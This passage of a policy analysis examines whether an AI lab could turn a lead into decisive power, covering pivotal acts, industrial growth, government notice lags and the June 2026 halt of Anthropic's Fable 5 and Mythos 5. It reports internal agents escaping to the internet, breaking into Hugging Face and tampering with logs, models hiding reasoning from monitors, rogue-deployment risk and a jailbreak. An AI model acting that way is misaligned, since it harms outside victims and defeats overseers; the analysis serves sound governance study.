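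In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture of AI as like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, with progress spread across many projects. He still gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world if it chose.

He argued that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have beaten them all. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. No country got that far ahead, because ideas leaked. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed. But if progress is 10 times as fast, a 3-year lead equals a 30-year lead at the old pace, and if it is 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 years does.

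He thought an AI project could get that far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Every project can use public ideas, but the leader can also use its secret ones. These help it find more ideas, so it accumulates them faster than anyone else. He argued that leaks would not become 10 to 100 times as common, since people and institutions would still be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also thought a lab would not have to sell its discoveries to survive, because investors already supported AI companies through years of losses.

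The leads of 2026 are too short for this argument. At 10 to 100 times the old speed, a three-month lead is worth 2.5 to 25 years of progress, which is below his threshold of 30 years. His own scenario can also fall short of the threshold. The leader's advantage there narrows to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At Christiano's speeds, six months would be worth 5 to 50 years.

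Kokotajlo later found a more basic mistake and withdrew the argument in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap in distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

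The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use. If these discoveries make the whole field move ten times as fast, rivals can rediscover three years' worth of secrets in under four months. A project then needs only a tenth of the lead to win, but its own lead shrinks by the same factor. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as extending a lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

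How much this correction matters depends on where progress comes from. In a software-driven takeoff, most new ideas may come from AI researchers inside one company that can keep them secret. The lead in months would then hold steady, as the safety-check example assumes. Kokotajlo himself thought that if one corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough.

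A commenter on the review added that spying and leaking may not speed up as much as technology does, which would make secrets easier to keep. Kokotajlo agreed but was unsure whether this would outweigh shrinking leads. He was also unconvinced that the other projects could stop the leader by pooling their work. He argued that AI research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face, so a coalition of projects would find sharing harder than an alliance of trading nations does.

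Christiano granted that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but he did not grant this for a company. The examples support him, because the fleets that made others obsolete belonged to states with shipyards and crews. A lab would have to turn its designs into equipment. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the delay for AI chips at many months to get a new design into production and years to build a new factory. If weapons take about as long, this route needs at least one to three years, and the lab's main weakness is that it could lose its lead during that time.

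Kokotajlo hoped that a winning project with an obedient AI would help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects rather than conquer anyone. That could produce a lasting peace, but only if governments agreed to it.

### Growing a robot industry

A lab could also try to build physical power from scratch by having robots build factories that make more robots. Forethought calls this an industrial explosion. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, its researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then machines build more machines without human workers, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom.

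Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. In the Forethought interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, he says this holds even with heavy regulation. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for output eventually doubling as often as once a week.

Growth starts much more slowly than that. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production now doubles about every three years and can't grow much faster until new factories open. A shortage of high-precision gears limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. Reaching that limit would take almost fifteen years at the present rate, or five if production doubled every year.

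The starting size matters even more. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output and doubles it every year would overtake everyone else combined in about 19 months, if their output stayed constant. A company growing at the same rate from 1% of world output, far more than any AI lab has, would need more than six and a half years. The lab would also have to find land, energy and materials in a country that lets it build.

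The lab's rivals in AI would catch up long before factories gave it much power. Forethought expects a purely software-driven intelligence explosion to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. Once progress also depends on better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence through their place in the supply chain. An explosion that also includes factories may favour countries with strong industry and permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. If the lab's answer to Branwen is to keep building until nobody can challenge it, a country with more factories could follow the same plan and finish first.

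### A single decisive intervention

Yudkowsky proposes a much quicker route. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he estimates that two years after the leading developer has AI capable of destroying the world, five others will have it too. The leader behaving safely doesn't solve this, because the next developer may be careless. He therefore thinks the first lab with a controllable AGI must carry out a "pivotal act", a single intervention large enough to prevent anybody else from building an AGI that kills everyone. His example of the scale required is disabling the world's AI chips, though he says he doesn't advocate it.

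He argues that a weak AI couldn't stop every dangerous AI project, because if a modest tool were enough, people could already do it. An AI that can do what people can't is powerful enough to be dangerous itself, so the lab must get its safety right before the first attempt. Preparation might take weeks or months, judging by how much faster than people such an AI would work, but that estimate isn't based on measurements. The weakest step is gaining confidence in the AI, which is harder under the pressure of a short lead.

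Critch (2022), in *Pivotal Act Intentions*, accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody will probably build an unsafe one if the world allows it. But he argues that the first lab to build AGI should not shut down the others by force. In his view, a company with that plan would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions would stop trusting it, and as it grew, its own staff would start to distrust each other. Competitors who learned of the plan would fear for their property and safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. If the company built the AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before someone stopped them.

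Critch also thinks the argument for acting alone leaves out the chance to persuade skeptics. On the way to AGI, he expects a lab to develop surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. They can then help regulate the technology. He agrees that humanity should have a way to shut down runaway AI hardware in an emergency, but thinks AGI companies should not be the ones planning to build it. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argues that spreading the work among many institutions would create safer relations between labs and militaries.

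Yudkowsky would reply that public persuasion would not stop another developer six months later. Their disagreement depends on whether governments can understand such a demonstration and act on it before a careless lab catches up. If they can, the lab doesn't need to act alone. Otherwise, Critch's alternative comes too late. Critch's point about the plan's effect on competitors holds in both cases, because the harm begins as soon as they hear of the plan.

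Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), expects a pivotal act to be risky or bloody unless takeoff is fast. If no one carries out such an act, he fears that AGI will spread to many owners and that whoever attacks first will probably win.

A pivotal act comes closest to answering Branwen's question, since it removes the rivals who would otherwise catch up. But people can rebuild what they have lost, so the lab would have to monitor the whole world for years. Its own government would also still exist and would have strong reasons to arrest the staff and take over the AI. Unless the lab could withstand that response, it would have gained time but not a secure outcome.

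### Becoming indispensable to a government

The remaining route is to work through a state that already has physical power. In his 2021 review, Kokotajlo imagined a corporation gaining control of the US government through lobbying, activism and some underhand dealing, all made more effective by AI. He said he had never imagined it fighting a war against the United States, and he noted that small groups often gain control of large ones. But he usually assumed that the company's own AI had already taken control of the company, in which case its human owners would gain nothing.

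A lab could also seek influence openly by offering the government better cyber defence, intelligence analysis and scientific research, and asking for restrictions on careless developers in return. This can begin before takeoff, so part of C may already be over when takeoff starts. Officials still have to test the systems, sign contracts and come to trust them, and faster AI doesn't speed up their decisions by the same amount. Six months to two years seems plausible for this route, though none of the work on takeoff measures it.

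The weakest step is keeping control of the decision. To show how useful its AI is, the lab has to tell officials what the AI can do, which reduces the notice lag, N, almost to zero. As the state depends more on the lab, it also has more reason to take charge of it. Competition weakens the lab's position too. In late 2026 a government that disliked one company's terms could have turned to another with a model about as good.

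Branwen asks advocates of a race who "you" will be when it is time to carry out the plan. In a partnership with the government, "you" would probably be the government. The partnership might well make the world safe, but it would count as a private exit only if the lab still made the decisive choices.

### A range for conversion time

A short estimate for C, the time a lab needs to turn its lead into a secure outcome, is three months, with two months to check the AI and one for a decisive intervention. A middle estimate is 18 months, enough for one round of new hardware or for a close partnership with a government. A long estimate is five years, enough for humanoid robot production to grow thirtyfold if it doubled every year.

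The lab must also finish before its rivals catch up, or find a way to stop them. If its lead is only one to three months, the middle and long estimates exceed it unless the lead grows or a government holds the rivals back. Only the decisive intervention might fit in that time, and a lab that spent two months of a three-month lead on safety checks would have one month left to carry it out. If rivals catch up first, the lab may never secure the outcome, in which case C has no finite value.

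Very little evidence supports these numbers, and an estimate of one month or ten years for C would be hard to refute. The three-month estimate assumes an untried intervention using an AI that nobody has built. The 18-month estimate combines delays in chip production with a guess about how quickly officials come to trust a supplier. The five-year estimate applies a growth rate calculated for a fully automated economy to an industry that still depends on human workers.

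## Estimating how soon a government would notice

While a lab improves its AI and works to secure the outcome, officials may not know that anything unusual is happening. The notice lag, N, is the time it takes for news of a dangerous advance to reach somebody in government, plus the time that person needs to work out what it means.

A government may take longer to notice an advance if the company uses the model only internally. Chan and colleagues warn in their paper on intelligence explosions that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders seeing it. A released model attracts complaints from users, tests by researchers and scrutiny from competitors. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model in internal use produces no such signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. The internal version may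 also be more dangerous, because companies often work with versions that comply with any request, and they can let a model change their code or launch training runs.

### What companies must report

Kwon and Casper compared the main rules that governments had passed or proposed by January 2026. Of these, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, deal with internal use most explicitly. Under both laws, a company must publish a report on a new model only when it offers the model to others. But every quarter, large developers must send regulators a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

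| Rule | Routine reports on internal use | Reports after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential summary every quarter | Within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Confidential summary every quarter | Within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | High-level description of the company's safety procedures | After a serious incident at any stage of a model's life |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But an advance in capability is not an incident, so if AI takes over most of a lab's research and nothing goes wrong, the company can wait for the next quarterly summary, which may be up to three months away and is six weeks away on average.

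Even then, the summary may not reveal much. A company has to review its risk assessment before it uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the word. Companies also decide for themselves which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains a little every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was big enough to report. Regulators receive summaries instead of test results and have no independent way to check the summaries.

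The summaries also go to state officials, but an order to halt a leading lab would more likely come from Washington. California and New York may forward what they receive but don't have to, and each handover adds to N.

In the EU, the AI Act probably applies when a company starts using a model internally, according to Kwon and Casper, though nobody has tested that reading. Even then, the company owes a detailed report on the model's capabilities only when it puts the model on the market. A proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model. But the department would first have to know which company to ask, and a purely internal system would give it no reason to ask. New York partly avoids this problem by requiring large developers to register, but the register lists companies, not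 the models they run.

### Thirty days of access before release

An executive order of June 2026 gave the US government a way to examine models directly. Labs can let federal officials test a new model for 30 days before release, under classified conditions and with protection for trade secrets. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes this as state access without formal state control, because participation is voluntary and the order requires no licence. Some AI executives reportedly believe the government expects early access anyway.

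Having the model is much better than having a company's summary of it, but officials get it only thirty days before release. If a lab uses a model for six months before releasing it, officials first see it after five months, and if the lab never releases it, they don't see it at all by this route. The Biden administration's 2023 order relied less on release, since it required developers to tell the government about their large computing clusters, which they have to build before they can train a model.

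### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators can see a model while it is still internal. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), in October 2026 the company gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic and other companies had already pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators in an accord with the White House. These arrangements help only with companies that agree to them, and the evaluators are not government officials.

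The first large study from inside Anthropic gives an idea of how long it takes to understand a lab's progress. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 people. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included models from other labs. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) dates the work from 12 August to 29 October. METR published the results on 5 November, twelve weeks after the work began.

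METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. An official who read only the published version would have to take the report's conclusion largely on trust. Even the full evidence was not decisive, since much of it had several plausible interpretations.

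METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this conclusion on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, so this was a warning sign and not yet the dangerous advance. Officials may have heard earlier in private, but the public delay was nearly as long as a four-month takeoff.

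During those weeks, the best public source was Anthropic's August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the private version that METR read. Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast, but its private central estimate was a speedup just below two, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic didn't say anything false, but an official relying on the public version would have been more confident than the company was that the speedup was still below two.

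Evaluators can also find things that no benchmark would reveal. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

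### What outsiders can see of automated research

Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. If the share grew at a constant rate, it increased about sevenfold every three months and was still below 4% in May. A regulator who reads one report every three months could therefore see a minor experiment in automation in one report and AI doing about a quarter of the lab's work in the next.

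The 26% figure doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the lab would work only 1.35 times as fast. METR estimates a larger speedup, probably in part because AI also helps with work that people supervise closely. If people still make the few most important decisions, the speed of those decisions could limit progress even when AI does 90% of the work.

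Companies choose whether to publish such figures and how to define them, and some of the evidence they have used was weak. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. METR also thought the report had neglected the chance that research would speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

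Independent tests avoid some of these problems, but they cover public models, not the labs' internal ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured time horizons for METR in November. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The best public models reached up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a lab had an internal model six months ahead of the public ones and the trend held, its horizon would be about 86 hours. Officials following the public figure would think AI could handle tasks that take a person a few days, when it could already handle tasks that take two working weeks.

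The tests also favour work with answers that a computer can check. METR included some tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Choosing a research direction is closer to these tasks than to coding, so a long time horizon could make a lab seem nearer to full automation than it is. An official could therefore overestimate or underestimate how close a lab is. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

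### Cloud companies and staff who speak out

Some information reaches the government without the lab's cooperation. Amazon's cloud business reportedly warned US officials about a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, shortly before the government restricted access to the model in June 2026. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies could become informal regulators, because labs depend on a few of them for training and security monitoring. However, Amazon's warning concerned a released product. A cloud company can see that a customer is using a lot of computing power, but it can't easily tell whether the computers are serving customers or doing research. A lab with its own data centres has no cloud company observing its computer use.

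Employees know more. Mills's report, which Axios published on 24 November 2026, is a good test of the other channels because it describes what people inside Anthropic and OpenAI already knew. Both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

Much of this was visible earlier. An Anthropic mathematician had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an unreleased version of Claude, so everyone knew that the company had a stronger model than those it had released. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment had written that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July also let the public know that internal models were dangerous. As Chan and colleagues recount, about 1,200 internal agents that were supposed to work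 separately on hacking tests coordinated through a makeshift message board. They got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. If the agents had stayed on OpenAI's own network, no outside victim could have raised the alarm.

Mills's sources revealed how badly the control tests were going and how seriously staff took it, information that had not been available through any public channel. California may have received it in the companies' confidential summaries, but outsiders can't tell. The report still gives officials little to act on. Anonymous sources can establish that there is a problem, but they seldom supply test results or the date a model became dangerous, so officials would have to investigate before they understood the problem.

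Two details in Mills's report suggest that N could get longer. Some people at the companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Rules that depend on release would then not cover the models that matter most. According to her sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. The lab itself might then be slow to notice a dangerous advance, and it couldn't report the advance until it did.

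The law gives potential whistleblowers uneven protection. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it makes large developers provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. An engineer without safety duties who sees AI taking over the research may not be protected. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act.

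### Indicators that would show automation earlier

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far a company has automated its research and how well people still oversee it. They regard four as especially suitable for confidential reports to governments:

- how the company divides its computing power between activities
- computing costs as a share of all research spending
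- how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as which model to train next
- how often AI systems try to subvert the research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment

The first two would be hard to miss in a takeoff. A lab that replaces researchers with AI shifts computing power from serving customers and training models towards internal use, and shifts spending from salaries to chips. Even a regulator with few experts could follow both, because doing so doesn't require understanding the research. Companies would still need a consistent way to classify their computing, and a rise in chips' share of spending could also mean that chips had become more expensive or that the company had bought more of them.

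Officials would use the other two to judge whether the automation is dangerous. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. If AI takes part in more of the important decisions while reviewers also find more defects in its work, that is worse than either change alone. Outsiders could estimate some measures without the company's help, such as the number of researchers it employs. None of the 14 measures gives a date on which research becomes automated, so a government would have to decide in advance what level should alarm it.

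### Notice lags for three kinds of lab

A lab that reports fully might need two weeks to confirm an advance and tell the government. Officials with people already inside the lab might then need a month to check it, making N six weeks. That month is much shorter than METR's eleven weeks because METR had to reconstruct a gradual change over a year, while officials with standing access would have followed it as it happened. If the lab sent only its quarterly summaries, and officials needed METR's eleven weeks to understand them, N would average about four months.

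Officials get 30 days of early access and need about a month to understand a model, so they understand it around the day it comes out. For a lab that reports only at release, N is therefore about as long as the lab uses the model internally before releasing it. Six months is a reasonable assumption, though no public data establish the usual figure. If new generations arrived every three months, officials would understand a model only once it was two generations behind the lab's best.

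A lab that conceals its progress can still be exposed by an incident or an employee. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month of a disclosure that officials believe. The average wait is then ten months, and investigating an uncooperative company might take two more, so N is about a year. The wait could vary widely, with a 34% chance of a disclosure within four months and a 15% chance of none within eighteen.

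| Lab's conduct | Time until officials hear | Time to understand | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports fully | 2 weeks | 1 month | 6 weeks |
| Reports only at release | 5 months | 1 month | 6 months |
| Conceals | 10 months | 2 months | 12 months |

The 10% monthly chance is a guess, and it would probably fall during a takeoff. If 1,000 employees know about the advance and each has a one in 10,000 chance per month of making a believable disclosure, the chance that at least one does is just under 10%. Once AI does the research, the company needs fewer people, and those who remain may understand less of what the AI is doing. If only 100 employees know, the monthly chance falls to 1% and the average wait rises to more than eight years, longer than even the five-year takeoff.

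## Estimating how fast an executive can order a halt

Officials who understand that a lab has made a dangerous advance still have to agree on a response, find a law that allows it, issue an order and get the company to obey. The reaction time, R, covers all these steps. Presidents and ministers can usually act faster than legislatures because they can use powers that already exist. The leading labs are American, so the US president's powers matter most. In June 2026 the Trump administration used one of these powers against Anthropic, and the company took its two most powerful released models offline the same evening.

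### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards against misuse, and released Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to far fewer users. It had repeatedly said that models of this class were too good at hacking to release to everyone without safeguards.

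Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what happened next as almost an accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. They told him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he spoke to Bessent that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

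On Friday morning Bessent and other senior officials, including the White House chief of staff, held an emergency meeting, and the National Security Agency (NSA) assessed Amazon's findings. 张's *Fable 5被封禁前24小时*, a Chinese summary of American reporting, gives the most detailed account of the calls that followed. At around noon the White House asked to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who came to the phone within 75 minutes. Over three calls, about six senior officials pressed him to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with them on a fix. He asked for more time and information.

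An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The deadline passed, and at 5:21pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Users had lost access by about 10pm. LBC reports that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to cut off "all users in all regions".

The accounts differ on some details. An administration official said that talks had already gone on for hours early on Friday, and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) links the 90 minutes to the letter instead of the earlier call. Either way, the government issued an order and had it obeyed within about a day and a half of Jassy's warning.

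### An export licence for users at home

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence to export something. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this is fast because the letter takes effect immediately, whereas an agency that wants a new rule normally has to publish a draft and take public comments. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

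An export rule can take a product away from Americans too. The regulations treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic therefore needed a licence before it could provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it had to shut out everybody to be sure of complying.

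The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The deemed-export rule also requires a "release" of technology, but someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

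Commerce could reply that a foreign lab can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. But people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from ordinary finished software, and the regulations still exclude finished software from deemed exports. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that the existing rules did not clearly cover such access.

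None of this delayed the order. The first lawsuit the Harvard Law Review mentions was filed on 23 June, eleven days after the models went offline. R can therefore be very short when a government is willing to act first and defend its authority later, at least if the company chooses to comply.

### A disputed alarm

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. As far as Anthropic could tell, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that no company can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, so the same standard would stop every new release in the industry.

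The government took the jailbreak much more seriously. David Sacks, a presidential adviser who usually opposes AI regulation, said it could make a cyberweapon operable. Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

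The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. According to Herrera and Nolan, the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the government had done part of the work before Jassy called, and a day and a half understates how long it would need to respond to a new concern.

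Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Earlier that month, according to Rozenshtein, Amodei had proposed letting the government block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism.

A process like that would make mistakes less likely but would also lengthen R. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and a hearing would add more time. A statute could avoid most of the delay by allowing a short halt first and an assessment afterwards, much as judges grant temporary restraining orders before a full hearing. That would be close to what happened in June, but with a time limit and a right of reply.

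### What the order left running

For a lab in the middle of a takeoff, losing its customers would matter much less than losing its researchers or its computers. The June order did not restrict the lab's computers. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government did not order a general shutdown. Lutnick's letter restricted who could have two named models. US citizens and permanent residents could use both, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that nothing in the directive stopped an American from forwarding the models' answers to a foreigner.

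Anthropic's American staff could therefore have kept using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for research, and the company could have kept training their successors. Anthropic did not say in its statement whether either happened. The legal restriction inside the company applied to foreign employees, who at an AI lab include many important researchers. Rozenshtein warns that such a control might even bar some of the people the company needed to fix the problem.

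Losing its foreign researchers would hurt a lab less as it automated its research. A company that relies on thousands of researchers from all over the world can't easily manage without the foreign ones. If AI does nearly all the work, a few dozen American supervisors might be enough to keep the takeoff going, and an order modelled on the June letter would barely slow it.

The order also did not cover older or rival systems. Anthropic had given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to roughly 200 organisations, and The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some of them kept their access. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) cites US officials and company executives as saying that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models. An administration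 official told Axios that other companies' models had not passed the level of danger set by Mythos.

The government showed that it could halt a lab's distribution of a model within hours, but it has not yet shown that it can stop a lab from developing one.

### Counting from other starting points

The response looks much slower if the clock starts earlier.

| Starting point | Time until the models went offline |
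|---|---|
| Early April: Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected companies | More than two months |
| 19 April: the press reports that the NSA is using it | Nearly eight weeks |
| Around the start of June: officials first threaten export controls | About two weeks |
| 9 June: Fable 5 launches | Three days |
| 11 June: Jassy calls Bessent | A day and a half at most |
| 12 June, 1pm: officials set a 90-minute deadline | Nine hours |
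| 12 June, 5:21pm: the letter arrives | Under five hours |

The government arguably already understood the danger by April. Anthropic had coordinated the release of Mythos Preview with national security agencies because the model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) shows that at least one agency soon had firsthand experience with the model. Government testers also helped attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch.

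But the government spent little of that time trying to stop anything. Herrera and Nolan report that it approved 111 organisations, many of them overseas, for access to Mythos. It threatened export controls only after learning that the model had reached a foreign company with suspected ties to China. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic says it received explicit approval to release Fable 5, while officials complain that the company did not honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity.

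The government therefore took two months to become willing to act and, once willing, a day and a half to do it. A lab in a takeoff would benefit from both delays. The NSA's early use of Mythos suggests why a government may be slow to become willing, since one that gets valuable intelligence from a lab's best model has a reason not to switch it off.

Lifting the restrictions took much longer than imposing them. On 26 June, two weeks after the order, Commerce allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak more than 99% of the time, and government testers judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

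The settlement should make a second halt faster. Spencer Fane reports that Anthropic promised officials access to frontier models before release, quick reports of jailbreaks, and information about malicious activity, all of which shorten the time officials take to learn of a problem. Commerce kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments, so another letter may be enough to order a second halt.

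Other labs seem to have learned from Anthropic's example. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after the government asked it to, though no order required it. An informal request backed by that example may now be the fastest way to delay a release.

### Closing the sky in 2001

American officials have stopped an entire industry even faster. On 11 September 2001 air traffic controllers in Boston heard a hijacker's voice over the radio at 8:24am. Planes hit the two towers of the World Trade Center at 8:46 and 9:03. By about 9:25 the national command centre of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had forbidden all take-offs. At 9:42 its staff learned from news reports that a plane had hit the Pentagon, and the operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport.

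About 4,500 aircraft were in the air, and the last landed at about 12:15pm. If we take the second crash as the moment everyone understood that this was an attack, the order took 39 minutes and compliance another two and a half hours.

Sliney gave the order on his first day in the job, without waiting for permission, although nobody had ever given such an order before. The FAA already controlled the airspace, its controllers were already talking to the pilots, and pilots were used to following their instructions. He also didn't need to work out which planes were dangerous, because the instruction was the same for all of them.

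Another order that morning was much less successful. The 9/11 Commission found that permission to shoot down hijacked planes reached the regional air defence headquarters at 10:31, almost half an hour after the last of them had crashed. The officers there did not pass it on to their pilots because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out. The decision had to come from the top of the government and travel down a chain of command, and then somebody would have had to judge which aircraft to fire on. An order to halt one kind of AI research while allowing the rest might need similar judgement.

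Reopening was again slower than closing. Airlines resumed limited flights only on 13 September, with new security rules.

### Ordering ventilators in 2020

The federal order to General Motors early in the Covid pandemic is an example of a government wanting a company to do something new. On 18 March 2020 Donald Trump issued an executive order that let the government use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put its orders for medical supplies first. General Motors had not yet received a federal order, but within two days it announced a partnership with Ventec, a small ventilator manufacturer.

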